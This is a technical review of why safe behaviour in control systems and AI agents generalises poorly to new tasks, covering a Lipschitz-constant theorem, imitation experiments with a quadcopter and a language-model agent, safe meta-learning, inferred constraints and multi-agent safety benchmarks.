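An agent sees example tasks paired with their controllers and has to infer the controller for a new task. The theory assumes the agent has learned every training task perfectly, so any error on a new task comes only from the change of task.

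### The lemma and the theorem

Lemma 1 limits how sharply the unsafe controller can change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})\le 2\|A\|\,\|B\|\,\|R^{-1}\|\,\big(1+2\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big).$$

It needs deviations to fade quickly. In the simplified form that appears in the proof, the condition is

$$\|A\|<\frac{1}{1+\sqrt2+\sqrt2\,\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|},$$

so at most 41% of a deviation may remain after one step, and usually less.

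The unsafe controller depends on the task through a matrix $P$, which gives the total future cost of a deviation. $P$ appears on both sides of the equation that defines it. Under the condition above, each pass through the equation shrinks any difference in $P$ to less than half its size. A change of size $\delta$ in the task therefore changes $P$ by less than $\delta+\delta/2+\delta/4+\dots=2\delta$. The rest of the bound comes from how strongly the controller depends on $P$.

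Theorem 1 compares the two controllers:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

It needs two more assumptions. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and must commute with each other and with $R$, so the system splits into directions that don't affect each other. The number $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how nearly a single direction combines the slowest fading of deviations, the strongest response to control and the smallest penalty on control effort. In the direction that comes closest, deviations must not vanish after one step, and disturbances must have some effect.

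To prove the theorem, the researchers show that the worst disturbance puts all its energy into the most vulnerable direction. They then construct a task in which one direction is clearly the most vulnerable and solve the problem exactly along that direction. If $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the entries of $A$, $B$ and $R$ for that direction, the safe controller changes with the task at a rate of $|b|/\big(r(1-|a|)\big)$. Comparing this rate with Lemma 1 gives the theorem.

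### Working through one dimension

With a single direction and $\|B\|=\|R^{-1}\|=1$, $\alpha$ is 1 and the guaranteed ratio is $1/(6\|A\|)$. This case can be solved exactly, which shows how much the theorem leaves out. The exact Lipschitz constants are $1/(1-\|A\|)$ for the safe controller and $\|A\|/(1-\|A\|^2)$ for the unsafe one.

| $\|A\|$ | Unsafe constant, upper bound from Lemma 1 | Unsafe constant, exact | Safe constant, exact | Ratio guaranteed by Theorem 1 | Exact ratio |
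|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 3.33 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 5 |

At $\|A\|=0.1$, the theorem guarantees that the safe controller is at least 1.67 times as sensitive to the task. At 0.2, it guarantees only a factor of 0.83, so the safe controller could be less sensitive. The theorem no longer shows that safety is harder once $\|A\|$ reaches 1/6, although its assumptions hold up to 0.26.

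This weakness arises partly because the last line of the proof drops a factor of $1/(1-\|A\|)$. With that factor, the guarantee at 0.2 would be 1.04. The exact ratio is well above 1 in every row, so in one dimension the researchers' conclusion holds in more cases than their theorem proves.

They point out that the guaranteed ratio can be made arbitrarily large. The table shows why. As $\|A\|$ falls, the safe constant falls slightly, towards 1, while the unsafe constant falls to zero. If almost nothing remains of a deviation after one step, an ordinary controller has almost nothing to do in any task, so it is very easy to predict. A huge ratio therefore means that the unsafe controller has become trivial, not that the safe controller has become hard to learn.

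The difference between the two constants is more informative than their ratio. In this case the difference is exactly $1/(1-\|A\|^2)$, which is about 1.01 at $\|A\|=0.1$ and 5.3 at $\|A\|=0.9$. By this measure, safety adds the most difficulty in systems where deviations die out slowly, and the theorem doesn't apply to those systems.

### What the Lipschitz constant hides

When $\|A\|=0.1$ and the task puts weight $q$ on deviations, with $q$ between 0 and 1, the safe controller's gain (the size of its correction per unit of deviation) is $q/0.9$ until it reaches 0.1 at $q=0.09$. For larger $q$, the gain stays at 0.1 because it already cancels all of the deviation that would otherwise remain.

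If the tasks are spread evenly, 91% of them have the same safe gain, while the unsafe gain rises from 0.008 to 0.05 across those tasks. The safe controller would therefore be easier to learn for most tasks. Its Lipschitz constant is still 11 times as large as the unsafe controller's, because the constant reflects only the steepest part of the curve.

The steep part also looks less dramatic relative to the size of the gains. For very small $q$, both gains are nearly proportional to $q$, and the safe gain is 11 times as large, which accounts for the whole ratio between their slopes. The theorem doesn't correct for the controllers' size, so it can't distinguish a controller that reacts more strongly from one that depends on the task in a more complicated way.

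With two directions, the safe gain is sensitive in a more serious way, because a small change to the weight in one direction can greatly change the gain in the other. Suppose one direction runs along the aisle and the other across it, both with 10% of a deviation left after each step and a weight of 0.05. The safe gain is then 0.0556 in each. Raising the weight along the aisle by 1%, to 0.0505, lowers the safe gain across the aisle by 27%, to 0.0408, although nothing about that direction has changed. The unsafe gain across the aisle stays the same.

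This happens because the safety guarantee is a single number for the whole system, set by the most vulnerable direction. Once the direction along the aisle is slightly more vulnerable, the other direction has some slack, and the standard method for computing $K_{\text{safe}}$ gives a controller that corrects less in that other direction. When the two directions are almost equally vulnerable, the drop in the gain is proportional to the square root of the change in the task. A tiny change in the task therefore has a disproportionately large effect, and no finite Lipschitz constant bounds how much the safe controller changes with the task.

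However, another controller gives the same worst-case guarantee without this sensitivity. It sets the gain in each direction separately, so the gain across the aisle would stay at 0.0556. The researchers use this controller as a step in their proof. They acknowledge that several controllers can be optimal and that they chose one as the teacher. In the example, the Lipschitz constant of the controller with separate gains is 1.11, still 11 times that of the unsafe controller.

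In this model, safety makes the controller more sensitive to the task, but how much more depends on which safe controller the teacher uses. A designer could choose a teacher that is easier to imitate, or accept a guarantee slightly worse than the best possible one, which also removes the square-root effect. The researchers describe the difficulty as inherent to safety, which is fair for the part that these choices don't remove.

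### Tests on linear systems

The researchers first estimated the Lipschitz constants numerically. They generated 4,800 tasks for each of many random four-dimensional systems, computed both controllers for each task, and recorded the largest ratio of change in the controller to change in the task across all pairs of tasks. The safe controller's constant was consistently larger, including in 90 experiments on systems that did not have to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on those assumptions.

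They then trained neural networks, the students, to imitate one teacher or the other. In the first experiment, on ten-dimensional systems, a student had to produce the whole controller from a task. It trained on 64,000 tasks and was tested on 16,000 others. In the second, it had to produce the correction from a task and a state, and it trained on only 800 tasks.

The researchers divided each squared error by the squared size of the teacher's output, then multiplied by 10,000. Because of this division, the safe controller's larger gains can't explain its larger errors here, although they could in the theorem.

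| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks from training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, learning whole controllers | safe | 1.21 | 1265.53 |
| | unsafe | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear control, learning from actions | safe | 2.16 | 4018.10 |
| | unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | safe, risk avoidance | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | safe, risk handling | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
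| Customer records | safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |
| | unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |

An error of 1265.53 means that the student's controller was typically off by about 36% of the teacher's size, compared with about 4% for an error of 14.16. The unsafe teacher's student did almost as well on new tasks as on old ones. The safe teacher's student had fitted its training tasks even more closely, but this helped little on new ones.

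The gap remained in larger systems but was harder to interpret. In 20 dimensions, the student of the safe teacher had an error of 1463.38 on new tasks, against 46.91 for the other student. It also had the larger error on its training tasks, 187.80 against 45.71, so the safe controllers were no longer as easy to learn as the others.

The theorem doesn't cover either experiment, because the systems in both had $\|A\|=0.5$, which breaks its first assumption whatever $B$ and $R$ are. It also doesn't predict an error 89 times as large. The sensitivity near ties may explain part of that difference, since a task in ten dimensions can come close to a tie in many ways.

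Limited numerical precision may also contribute. A program finds the safe controller by repeatedly halving an interval to search for the best achievable guarantee. In the one-dimensional example with a weight of 0.05, if the search stopped 1% above the lowest worst-case cost, the gain would be 0.040 instead of 0.056. A student can memorise such errors on its training tasks but can't predict them on new ones. Training a student on the separate controller, or on one with a slightly looser guarantee, would show how much of the gap remains without these effects.

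### A quadcopter that can't see the obstacles

In the second setting, a simulated quadcopter (a small helicopter with four rotors) has two seconds to fly to a target, and each target is a separate task. The researchers trained three teachers. One ignored safety, one avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and one trained against an adversary that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight. Students learned from flights to 30 targets, and the researchers tested them on ten others.

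On new targets, the error was about six times as large with the teacher that avoided the cubes as with the unsafe teacher, and about eight times as large with the teacher that handled disturbances. The typical error was 12% of the teacher's action for the teacher that avoided the cubes, 14% for the one that handled disturbances and 5% for the unsafe one. The gap is much smaller than in linear control, but still substantial.

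The student's only inputs were the quadcopter's state and the position of its target, so it could learn where the cubes were only from the teacher's detours. If the route to a new target passed a cube that no training flight had come near, the student would not have learned to avoid it. A student that could sense the cubes might learn one rule, such as steering away from anything close, and use it on the way to every target.

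The GCBF+ results support this idea, since the robots sensed nearby obstacles directly and almost all of them stayed safe among obstacles in much larger teams. A policy that can observe danger directly has less need to infer it from the task description. The researchers suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between the two.

The safe teachers could also train for up to 1,000 rounds, compared with 200 for the unsafe teacher, because they needed longer to reach a comparable level. Longer training may make a neural network respond more irregularly to its inputs, which would make it harder for a student to copy whether or not the teacher was safe. Training an unsafe teacher for 1,000 rounds would test this.

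### A language model that keeps customer records

In the third setting, a language model fills in forms in a customer database through a web browser. A task is a type of request, such as creating an account with a name, a phone number and a state. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without a list of seven safety rules in its instructions. Some rules cover risk avoidance, such as notifying the user before saving personal data, and others cover risk handling, such as warning the user before entering an obviously fake email address.

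The student was a small open model, LLaMA-3.2 with about a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations of 24 tasks and tested it on six others. The student never received the safety rules and had to infer them from the demonstrations.

On new tasks, the error rose by 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and by 1.2 with the unsafe one. Of the three results, this one is the closest to how companies use language models, and it also has the smallest gap.

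The gap is hard to interpret because an action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's action character for character. The safe teacher's actions include warnings in ordinary language, so a student that warned the user in slightly different words was marked wrong. The safe demonstrations contain 324 more actions than the unsafe ones, or 12% of their total, and many of these are probably warnings. If the student gave appropriate warnings on new tasks but seldom matched the teacher's exact wording, that alone could account for most of the gap.

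The researchers could have used a better measure. Their test environment includes programs that automatically check whether a sequence of actions follows the safety rules. Running these programs on the students' actions would have shown how often the students actually broke a rule on new tasks.

### Copying errors and accidents

None of the three experiments reports how often a student acted unsafely. A quadcopter whose actions differ from its teacher's by 12% may still avoid every cube if the teacher kept a wide margin, but a much smaller error may cause a crash if the teacher flew close to the edges.

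*End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) connects imitation with safety more directly, using Lipschitz constants to bound how far imitation can weaken a barrier condition. If the expert meets the condition by a large enough margin, the learned controller is safe despite its errors. According to the paper, finding and using the exact constants may be impractical, and the bounds will probably be conservative. In its simulation, a controller that worked from camera images kept the system inside the safe set on every run shown, even with smaller margins than the theory requires. A similar analysis of the quadcopter would show whether a typical error of 12% is dangerous.

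The experiments also compare two students, one for each teacher, and do not measure task skill and safety in the same student. When the safe teacher's student makes a mistake on a new target, it may enter a cube or just arrive late. To show that an agent keeps its skill on new tasks but loses its safety, an experiment would have to measure both in one agent, for example by recording how close it gets to the target and how many cubes it enters.

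In these experiments, safe behaviour was harder to predict for new tasks than unsafe behaviour, even with the same kind of student, the same tasks and, in most cases, a similar fit on the training tasks. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a low error on the training tasks that a safe teacher's behaviour will carry over, or from an unconstrained agent's success on new tasks that a safe agent will do equally well.

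### Agents that learn from reward

The researchers list as their first limitation that all the students imitated a teacher, whereas most of the algorithms in the earlier sections learn from reward and cost. The Lipschitz argument could still apply to those algorithms if the policy receives a description of the task, because it too must change its behaviour between tasks. But a student has to reproduce its teacher's choice among several safe solutions, while an agent that learns from reward can settle on any of them, including one that changes little between tasks. In the hall with the pillar, such an agent might always pass on the left, even though this makes the route to some shelves longer.

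A policy trained with a method such as MACPO learns a single task and has no input that describes another. It may fail on a new task simply because it receives no information about what has changed. The Lipschitz constant of the map from tasks to behaviour is irrelevant to such a failure.

One result with a language model is more encouraging than the imitation experiments. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) describes a robot planner whose training goes beyond imitation, using formal verification to enforce safety and a curriculum that builds up to complex tasks. It reports that safety generalised strongly across several planning domains and that the planner outperformed leading proprietary models.

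This is evidence that good training can preserve much of a planner's safety when the task changes. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because a planner can be safer than its competitors on new tasks and still have lost more safety than skill. Testing the Lipschitz argument would require training the same planner without the safety requirement and comparing how much each version loses on new tasks.

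### What a version for teams would need

The theorem and all three experiments concern one agent, so everything that follows about teams is inference. The mathematics does apply unchanged to one simple kind of team, in which a central controller moves several robots that don't physically affect each other. Their states can form one long vector, and each robot then corresponds to one or more directions in the model.

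The two directions in the example can represent two robots, robot 1 and robot 2. If robot 1's task becomes 1% more demanding, the safe controller for robot 2 reduces its gain by 27%, even though robot 2's task hasn't changed. Without the safety requirement, robot 2's controller would stay the same. A shared guarantee can therefore make each robot's safe behaviour depend on every other robot's task, even if the robots never meet.

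Setting a separate limit for each robot avoids this, because robot 2 would keep its gain whatever robot 1 was doing. This would be a reason to prefer individual limits over a team limit when tasks change often, besides the question of who bears the risk. But each robot can have its own guarantee here only because the robots don't interact, so this approach wouldn't work for a requirement that two robots stay a minimum distance apart.

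A theorem for realistic teams would have to include that interaction and let each robot act on its own observations, whereas the controller in the model knows the whole state. The right behaviour for one robot would depend on its partners' policies as well as on the task, so the relevant map would have more inputs. Its Lipschitz constant could be large even for a fixed task if the safe response changes sharply with the partner, as when a robot that passes on the left replaces one that passes on the right. The constant could be small if the robots follow a convention that works for every task, such as always keeping to the right.

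Even without such a theorem, researchers could run the comparison proposed for the polished floor, with safe and unsafe versions of a team and of a single robot, but train them by imitation and change their destinations instead of the floor. Repeating the experiment with agents trained on reward would show whether any extra loss in the safe team depends on imitation.

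## Training on many tasks and learning constraints that carry over

A policy trained on a single task has no input that describes another task and no practice in adjusting to one. Some researchers therefore train on a whole family of tasks, so that a new member of the family needs little further learning. Others infer a safety constraint from demonstrations of several tasks and impose it on later ones, or give the policy its cost limit as an input. More training tasks may not be enough on their own, because safe behaviour can change sharply from one task to the next, as Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), the group that compared safe and unsafe teachers, argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*

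### A better starting policy

Meta-learning uses experience from many tasks to learn a new one faster. Khattar, Ding and colleagues applied it to CMDPs in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024, first appeared in 2023) and proved what they call the first guarantees for this setting.

In this method, tasks arrive one at a time. The agent trains on each with CRPO, an algorithm that raises the reward when every cost is within its limit and otherwise lowers a cost that exceeds its limit. After each task, the method moves the starting policy for the next task closer to the policy just learned, giving more weight to the states that the learned policy visits often. It also adjusts the learning rate.

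A better start helps because of a bound on what CRPO can achieve in $M$ updates. If the algorithm knows the value of every action exactly, the lost reward and the excess cost are each at most

$$\frac{2D}{\alpha M}+\alpha B,\qquad B=\frac{4c_{\max}^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the task's best policy and the starting policy. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the bound becomes $2\sqrt{2DB/M}$. Either a starting policy with a quarter of the divergence or four times as many updates would therefore halve the bound.

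The bound is very loose. For a grid with 16 cells and four moves, costs of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $D=1$, it falls to 0.1 only after about 200 million updates. The agents in the experiments had between five and ten updates.

Training on more tasks can reduce $D$ only as far as the tasks resemble each other. If a robot must pass a pillar on the left in half the tasks and on the right in the other half, the best single starting policy goes each way half the time. Its divergence from the correct choice at that point is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many tasks are used in training.

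The safety guarantee limits only the excess cost averaged over tasks, so a task that ends 0.1 below its limit can cancel one that ends 0.1 above. It also covers only the policy at the end of training on each task, so the agent may break the limit while it adapts. Khattar and colleagues leave guaranteeing zero violations and handling teams of agents to future work.

They tested the method on a new task from each of several families, including these three:

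| Environment | Training tasks | Similar tasks | Less similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, a 4×4 grid with holes | 10 | grids differ from the first in one cell | each cell is solid with probability 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm | 50 | small changes to masses and balance | noise with three times the variance |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 100 | target speeds of 0.35 to 0.65 m/s | target speeds of 0 to 1 m/s |

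The method had little advantage over starting from a policy trained on another task when the tasks were similar, but it brought costs within their limits sooner than the alternatives when the tasks were less similar. On the half-cheetah, for example, the policy from another task earned a high reward but did not meet the cost limit within ten steps of training. Averaging the old policies worked badly even on similar tasks.

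Even the less similar tasks were closely related, since a cheetah that learns to run at a new speed has the same body and the same limit on its head movements. The researchers also judged safety by how quickly costs fell to the limit, which allows some violations before that point.

### Staying within the limit while adapting

Those early violations are the main objection to safe meta-learning. Kwon and colleagues point out that adaptation often takes many interactions and may break constraints, and that trial and error on real patients would be unethical. They instead use the glucose shield, which leaves the policy unchanged but depends on accurate forecasts.

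Another approach is to adapt only through policies already known to be safe. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. Cho and Sun (2024) guaranteed safety only after the policy had adapted. Xu and Zhu (2025) guaranteed it throughout adaptation, but assumed that the new task was known. Ni and Kamgarpour do not make that assumption.

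Their training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm. The program samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set, chosen so that almost every sampled task is close to one in the set. Two tasks are close if their rewards, costs, starting states and next-state probabilities all differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For each task in the set, the program computes a near-optimal policy. It also looks for one cautious policy that stays within the cost limit by a margin $\xi$ on every task in the set, for instance by repeatedly improving the policy on the task where it exceeds the limit most. Finally, it records the reward and cost of both policies on each task.

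On the real task, the program picks the candidate policy with the highest recorded reward, but at first runs only the cautious policy. If the cautious policy's results differ from the record for the candidate's task by more than chance and $\varepsilon$ can explain, the new task must be a different one, and the program discards the candidate without running it. Otherwise, it begins running the candidate in a small share of episodes, deciding at random before each episode whether to use it, and raises that share as long as the results match the records.

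The candidate's first share of episodes is tiny because the algorithm allows for the worst case. If the limit is 0.1 and the cautious policy has an expected cost of 0.02, the margin is 0.08. With $\gamma=0.99$, the candidate would at first run in about one episode in 2,500.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the program runs during adaptation meets the limit. But the guarantee covers expected cost averaged over the random choice between the two policies. A candidate with a true expected cost of 0.9 could therefore run in up to one episode in 11 while the mixture still met the limit of 0.1. In the episodes it ran, the robot's expected cost would be nine times the limit. That may be acceptable when the harm is a scratched shelf, but in medical treatment one such episode could kill a patient.

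The proof also assumes that a single cautious policy is safe for every task in the family. Two units of insulin would suit both earlier diabetes patients, whose blood sugar starts at 200 mg/dL and falls by 30 or 50 per unit. But a third patient whose blood sugar falls by only 5 per unit needs at least four units to reach 180, and four units would kill the patient whose blood sugar falls by 50. No single dose suits all three, so a policy would have to tell the patients apart before it could treat them safely.

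Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in a 7×7 grid with some dangerous cells. The tasks differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray. The best route is a short one between the dangerous cells when moves are reliable, and a longer one around the edge when they are not. They drew ten test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The algorithm never broke the limit, and while adapting it lost about half as much reward as the best alternative.

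The three alternatives never broke the limit either, because all the methods started from the same cautious policy. In this experiment, training on many tasks added only speed. The cautious policy was unusually easy to find, since any policy that is safe in the noisiest grid is safe in the others.

The constants in the proof are demanding even for this small problem. It requires

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\xi}{8L+18},\qquad L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

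where $L\varepsilon$ bounds the change in a policy's expected cost between two close tasks, by much the same argument as the bound for changed dynamics. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is 190. The largest possible margin is 0.15 if costs are scaled to at most 1, so $\varepsilon$ can't exceed about 0.0001. The stored policies would then have to cover the range of error rates in steps of less than 0.0003, which would take several hundred of them. The rule for when to give the candidate its first episodes would also require more than two million episodes with the cautious policy. These are worst-case figures, and an engineer could loosen them at the price of the guarantee.

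### A family of tasks or a new field

The number of stored policies grows quickly with the number of ways tasks can differ. If warehouses differ only in floor friction and ten settings cover its range, ten policies are enough. If braking, load, aisle width, sensor noise and battery level also vary independently, covering them all at the same resolution takes a million policies. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training in advance offers little benefit when tasks are spread evenly over many dimensions. They also prove a matching lower bound on the interaction required, so no algorithm could do much better on the hardest families of tasks.

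All tasks in a family share the same states and actions. The measure of closeness compares what happens after the same action in the same state, so it isn't defined between a warehouse robot and a power grid. An engineer could run the algorithm again on a family of simulated grids, but nothing learned from the robots would help. Ni and Kamgarpour also leave to future work new tasks that come from a different distribution than the training tasks, as when a floor is more slippery than any in the simulator.

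### What several demonstrations reveal

Both meta-learning methods require a cost function specified in advance. It is sometimes easier to demonstrate safe behavior to a robot and have a program infer the constraint.

In one example, a robot can move up, down, left or right in a hall of nine cells. An expert always takes a shortest safe route.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | route 1 | route 1 | route 1 |
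| **Centre** | start of route 1 | never visited | end of route 1 |
| **Bottom** | start of route 2 | route 2 | end of route 2 |

On route 1, the expert goes from the left end of the centre row to the right end through the top row. This takes four moves instead of the two needed to go straight across, so the middle cell must be forbidden. Route 1 alone does not show which cells in the bottom row are forbidden, because a detour through that row would also have taken four moves. The expert may have avoided the row because it is forbidden, or may simply not have needed it. Each of its three cells could be allowed or forbidden, which leaves eight possible maps.

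A program that forbids everything the expert didn't do would close the bottom row, so the robot could never collect anything from there. Route 2 shows that all three bottom cells are allowed, which leaves only one possible map. A second trip along the top row would have added no information, so the variety of the demonstrations matters more than their number.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, uses this reasoning. Its algorithm samples trajectories that score lower on the expert's cost function than the demonstrated ones and treats them as unsafe. It then searches for a set of forbidden states that every unsafe trajectory enters and every demonstration avoids.

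*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that works with neural networks. The program is given the reward for each task and demonstrations by a safe expert. In each round, it trains one policy per task under its current estimate of the constraint. It then changes the estimate to penalise those policies as much as possible relative to the experts, while every expert still satisfies it. The constraint therefore tends to penalise behaviour that earns a high reward but that no expert chose. With only one task, the program can end up forbidding every state the expert didn't visit, including safe ones. Adding tasks corrects some of these errors, because the experts in those tasks visit some of the safe states that would otherwise be forbidden.

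Kim and colleagues show that identifying an arbitrary constraint exactly may require as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and that each policy must reach the limit the constraint sets. In the hall above, that would be 36 policies. Two routes were enough there only because every cell was either fully allowed or fully forbidden.

They also prove a more practical result for new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The number of training tasks required grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints, but halving the permitted error quadruples it. The guarantee again covers the average over tasks, so the policy for a particular new task may still be unsafe.

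The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a cost of 1 for each step inside one. Kim and colleagues supplied demonstrations of ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. The program recovered most of the maze when it learned from all ten together, and its policies matched the experts in reward and violations. When it learned from a single task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed.

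This is good evidence that training on several tasks helps narrow down a constraint. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the program had seen demonstrations of all ten tasks and the researchers report no test on an eleventh. There was also no separate adaptation phase in which to count violations. In simpler single-task experiments, the policies broke the true constraint early in training, which is harmless in a simulator, and gradually came to match the expert.

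The method assumes that tasks share the same dynamics and constraint and differ only in their rewards. It would suit robots that switch from deliveries to restocking in the same hall. In a different hall, a constraint learned as a map of forbidden positions would be useless, but one based on distance to the nearest shelf might still apply.

A simpler approach, which Kim and colleagues attribute to Lindner and colleagues (2023), doesn't require knowing the reward. It treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the robot choose only among random mixtures of the demonstrations. If every demonstration meets an expected-cost limit, so does every mixture. But the robot can only replay what the experts did, so it may do a new task very badly.

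### One policy for several limits

Mixing also helps when only the cost limit changes. Suppose an engineer has one policy for a limit of 0.05 and another for 0.2, and an insurer now demands 0.1. If the robot uses the stricter policy in two shifts out of three and the looser one in the third, its expected cost is at most

$$\tfrac23\cdot 0.05+\tfrac13\cdot 0.2=0.1 .$$

This also works for a cap on the probability of a collision, but not for CVaR, because most of the worst shifts would come from the looser policy. No mixture of these two policies can guarantee a limit of 0.01, which is stricter than either was trained for.

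A policy that takes the limit as an input extends this idea to a continuous range. During training, the program draws a random limit for each episode, passes it to the network and penalises costs above it. Passing the network a Lagrange multiplier instead would not be enough. For the robot with the short aisle and the detour, the right multiplier is 10 for every limit $d$ between 0 and 0.3, but the best policy changes with the limit, taking the short aisle with probability $d/0.3$.

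Some methods already come close to this. A policy that observes its remaining contact budget can work under a limit of five contacts instead of ten if its count starts at five and training included such counts. Def-MARL trains one network for many targets, but the targets apply to the task loss. Its tests show that conditioning on a target can work for a team, but they don't show whether the team would respect a new safety limit.

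An adjustable limit could also help after a change in the dynamics, if engineers can measure the real cost. When worn brakes raise the cost of the short aisle from 0.3 to 0.45, the policy's real cost is 1.5 times the limit it is given. Engineers could bring the real cost back to 0.1 by entering a limit of 0.067 instead of 0.1. The policy can't make this correction by itself, because its input includes the cost the company permits but not the condition of the brakes.

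A policy has to do more to follow a constraint stated in words than one stated as a number. To follow the instruction "stay half a metre away from people", a robot has to recognise people, judge distances, and connect the words to both. If it has also learned to stay a metre away from forklifts, it might correctly interpret a new instruction to stay a metre away from people. But a proof that it meets a numerical cost limit would not show that it has understood the instruction.

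In the customer-record experiment by Slutzky and colleagues, only the teacher received the written safety rules. A follow-up could give the student the same rules and then change one, to test whether the student follows the written rules or repeats what it learned in training.

### Teams with a label for each scenario

All the experiments with meta-learning and inferred constraints described above used a single agent. Sheikh and Bölöni (2019), in *Universal Policies to Learn Them All*, ran an early multi-agent experiment with policies that take a description of the situation as input. Four simulated bodyguards protected a person walking among ten bystanders. The researchers measured the remaining threat, which depended on how close bystanders got to the person with a clear line of sight. The reward penalised the threat, and there was no cost limit.

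Separate teams were trained with MADDPG in four scenarios, then swapped between scenarios for testing. Each row shows one test scenario, and lower numbers mean less threat.

| Tested in | Team from random places | Team from mall | Team from street | Team from red carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places | 1.39 | 3.49 | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Shopping mall | 1.80 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| Street | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 2.64 |
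| Red carpet | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

In every scenario, the team trained there did best, but the other teams' losses varied widely. On the street, the red-carpet team left more than eight times as much threat as the street team, probably because most bystanders on the red carpet stay behind a line, so its bodyguards had little practice with moving crowds. The team trained among randomly placed landmarks did only about 15% worse than the local team in the mall and 26% worse on the street. Sheikh and Bölöni conclude that standard algorithms fail to generalise across scenarios, but their table suggests that a varied training scenario prevents much of the loss. Similarly, league training against varied opponents made racing drones safer.

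The method gives the policy and the critic a label for the current scenario. It also reuses each recorded run by recalculating its rewards as if the run had taken place in another scenario. In the reported experiments, a single team trained this way did better than the four specialist teams. A standard MADDPG team trained on all four scenarios without a label did much worse, so training on varied scenarios wasn't enough by itself here.

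All four test scenarios appeared in training. The scenario label is a list of four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so it has no entry for a fifth scenario. A description in terms of crowd density or walking speed would at least let the policy interpolate. Each scenario also had its own reward weights, so the tuning of the penalty did not carry over, although the policy did.

Extending Ni and Kamgarpour's method from one robot to a team would raise a new problem, because the robots could end up following different policies. Suppose each of three robots independently runs the candidate policy in 10% of shifts and the cautious one otherwise. The team would then mix the two policies in 27% of shifts, and the training records don't cover such mixtures. Even if each policy is safe when the whole team follows it, robots following different policies may collide, for instance if one policy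 keeps left and the other keeps right. The robots could avoid this by making one random choice for the whole team before each shift.

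## What the benchmarks and field studies test

A company that wants its robots to share a warehouse safely has to judge most methods by results from other problems. How useful those results are depends on what the researchers changed between training and testing. The main benchmarks for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning usually test agents under the same conditions they trained in, and the team is often a single robot whose limbs act as separate agents.

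### Teams that share one body

Gu and colleagues built two sets of tasks to test MACPO, because no public benchmark for safe MARL existed. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of a running robot. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives examples with six agents in a two-legged "half-cheetah" and eight in a four-legged "ant". In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, the agents control parts of robot arms that must put a peg into a hole. Gu and colleagues reported costs and rewards on the same tasks the agents trained on, and left physical tests for later.

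What counts as unsafe varies between tasks. In one of the group's tasks, coming within 1.8 metres of a wall incurs a cost. In the half-cheetah task that *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the robot runs along a corridor with moving obstacles. The corridor walls restrict its movement but add no cost, so scraping along one would be unsafe only in the first task.

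*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds eight multi-agent tasks that also divide one body among several agents, with a cost for running too fast. In other tasks in the suite, two robot hands throw and catch a ball, with a cost when a finger joint bends too far, but the multi-agent comparison uses only the running tasks.

These tasks test coordination well, since one agent's leg can trip the whole robot. But the agents can't crash into each other, no agent can join or leave, and a larger team only divides the same joints among more agents. Changing the team size can also change the constraint. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), the speed threshold is 2.522 when two agents control the ant and 2.418 when four do.

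The suite is more useful for testing whether an algorithm carries over to new tasks, because Ji and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters for each multi-agent algorithm. They also ran single-agent algorithms on the same six bodies. The table shows the average cost per episode, which has a limit of 25.

| Body | CPO, one agent | MACPO, several agents | PPO-Lag, one agent | MAPPO-Lagrangian, several agents |
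|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 14.1 | 3.4 with two, 0.2 with four | 5.4 | 0.0 with two, 0.0 with four |
| Half-cheetah | 5.7 | 32.1 with two, 9.3 with six | 0.0 | 0.3 with two, 0.6 with six |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 25.8 with three | 22.3 | 0.0 with three |
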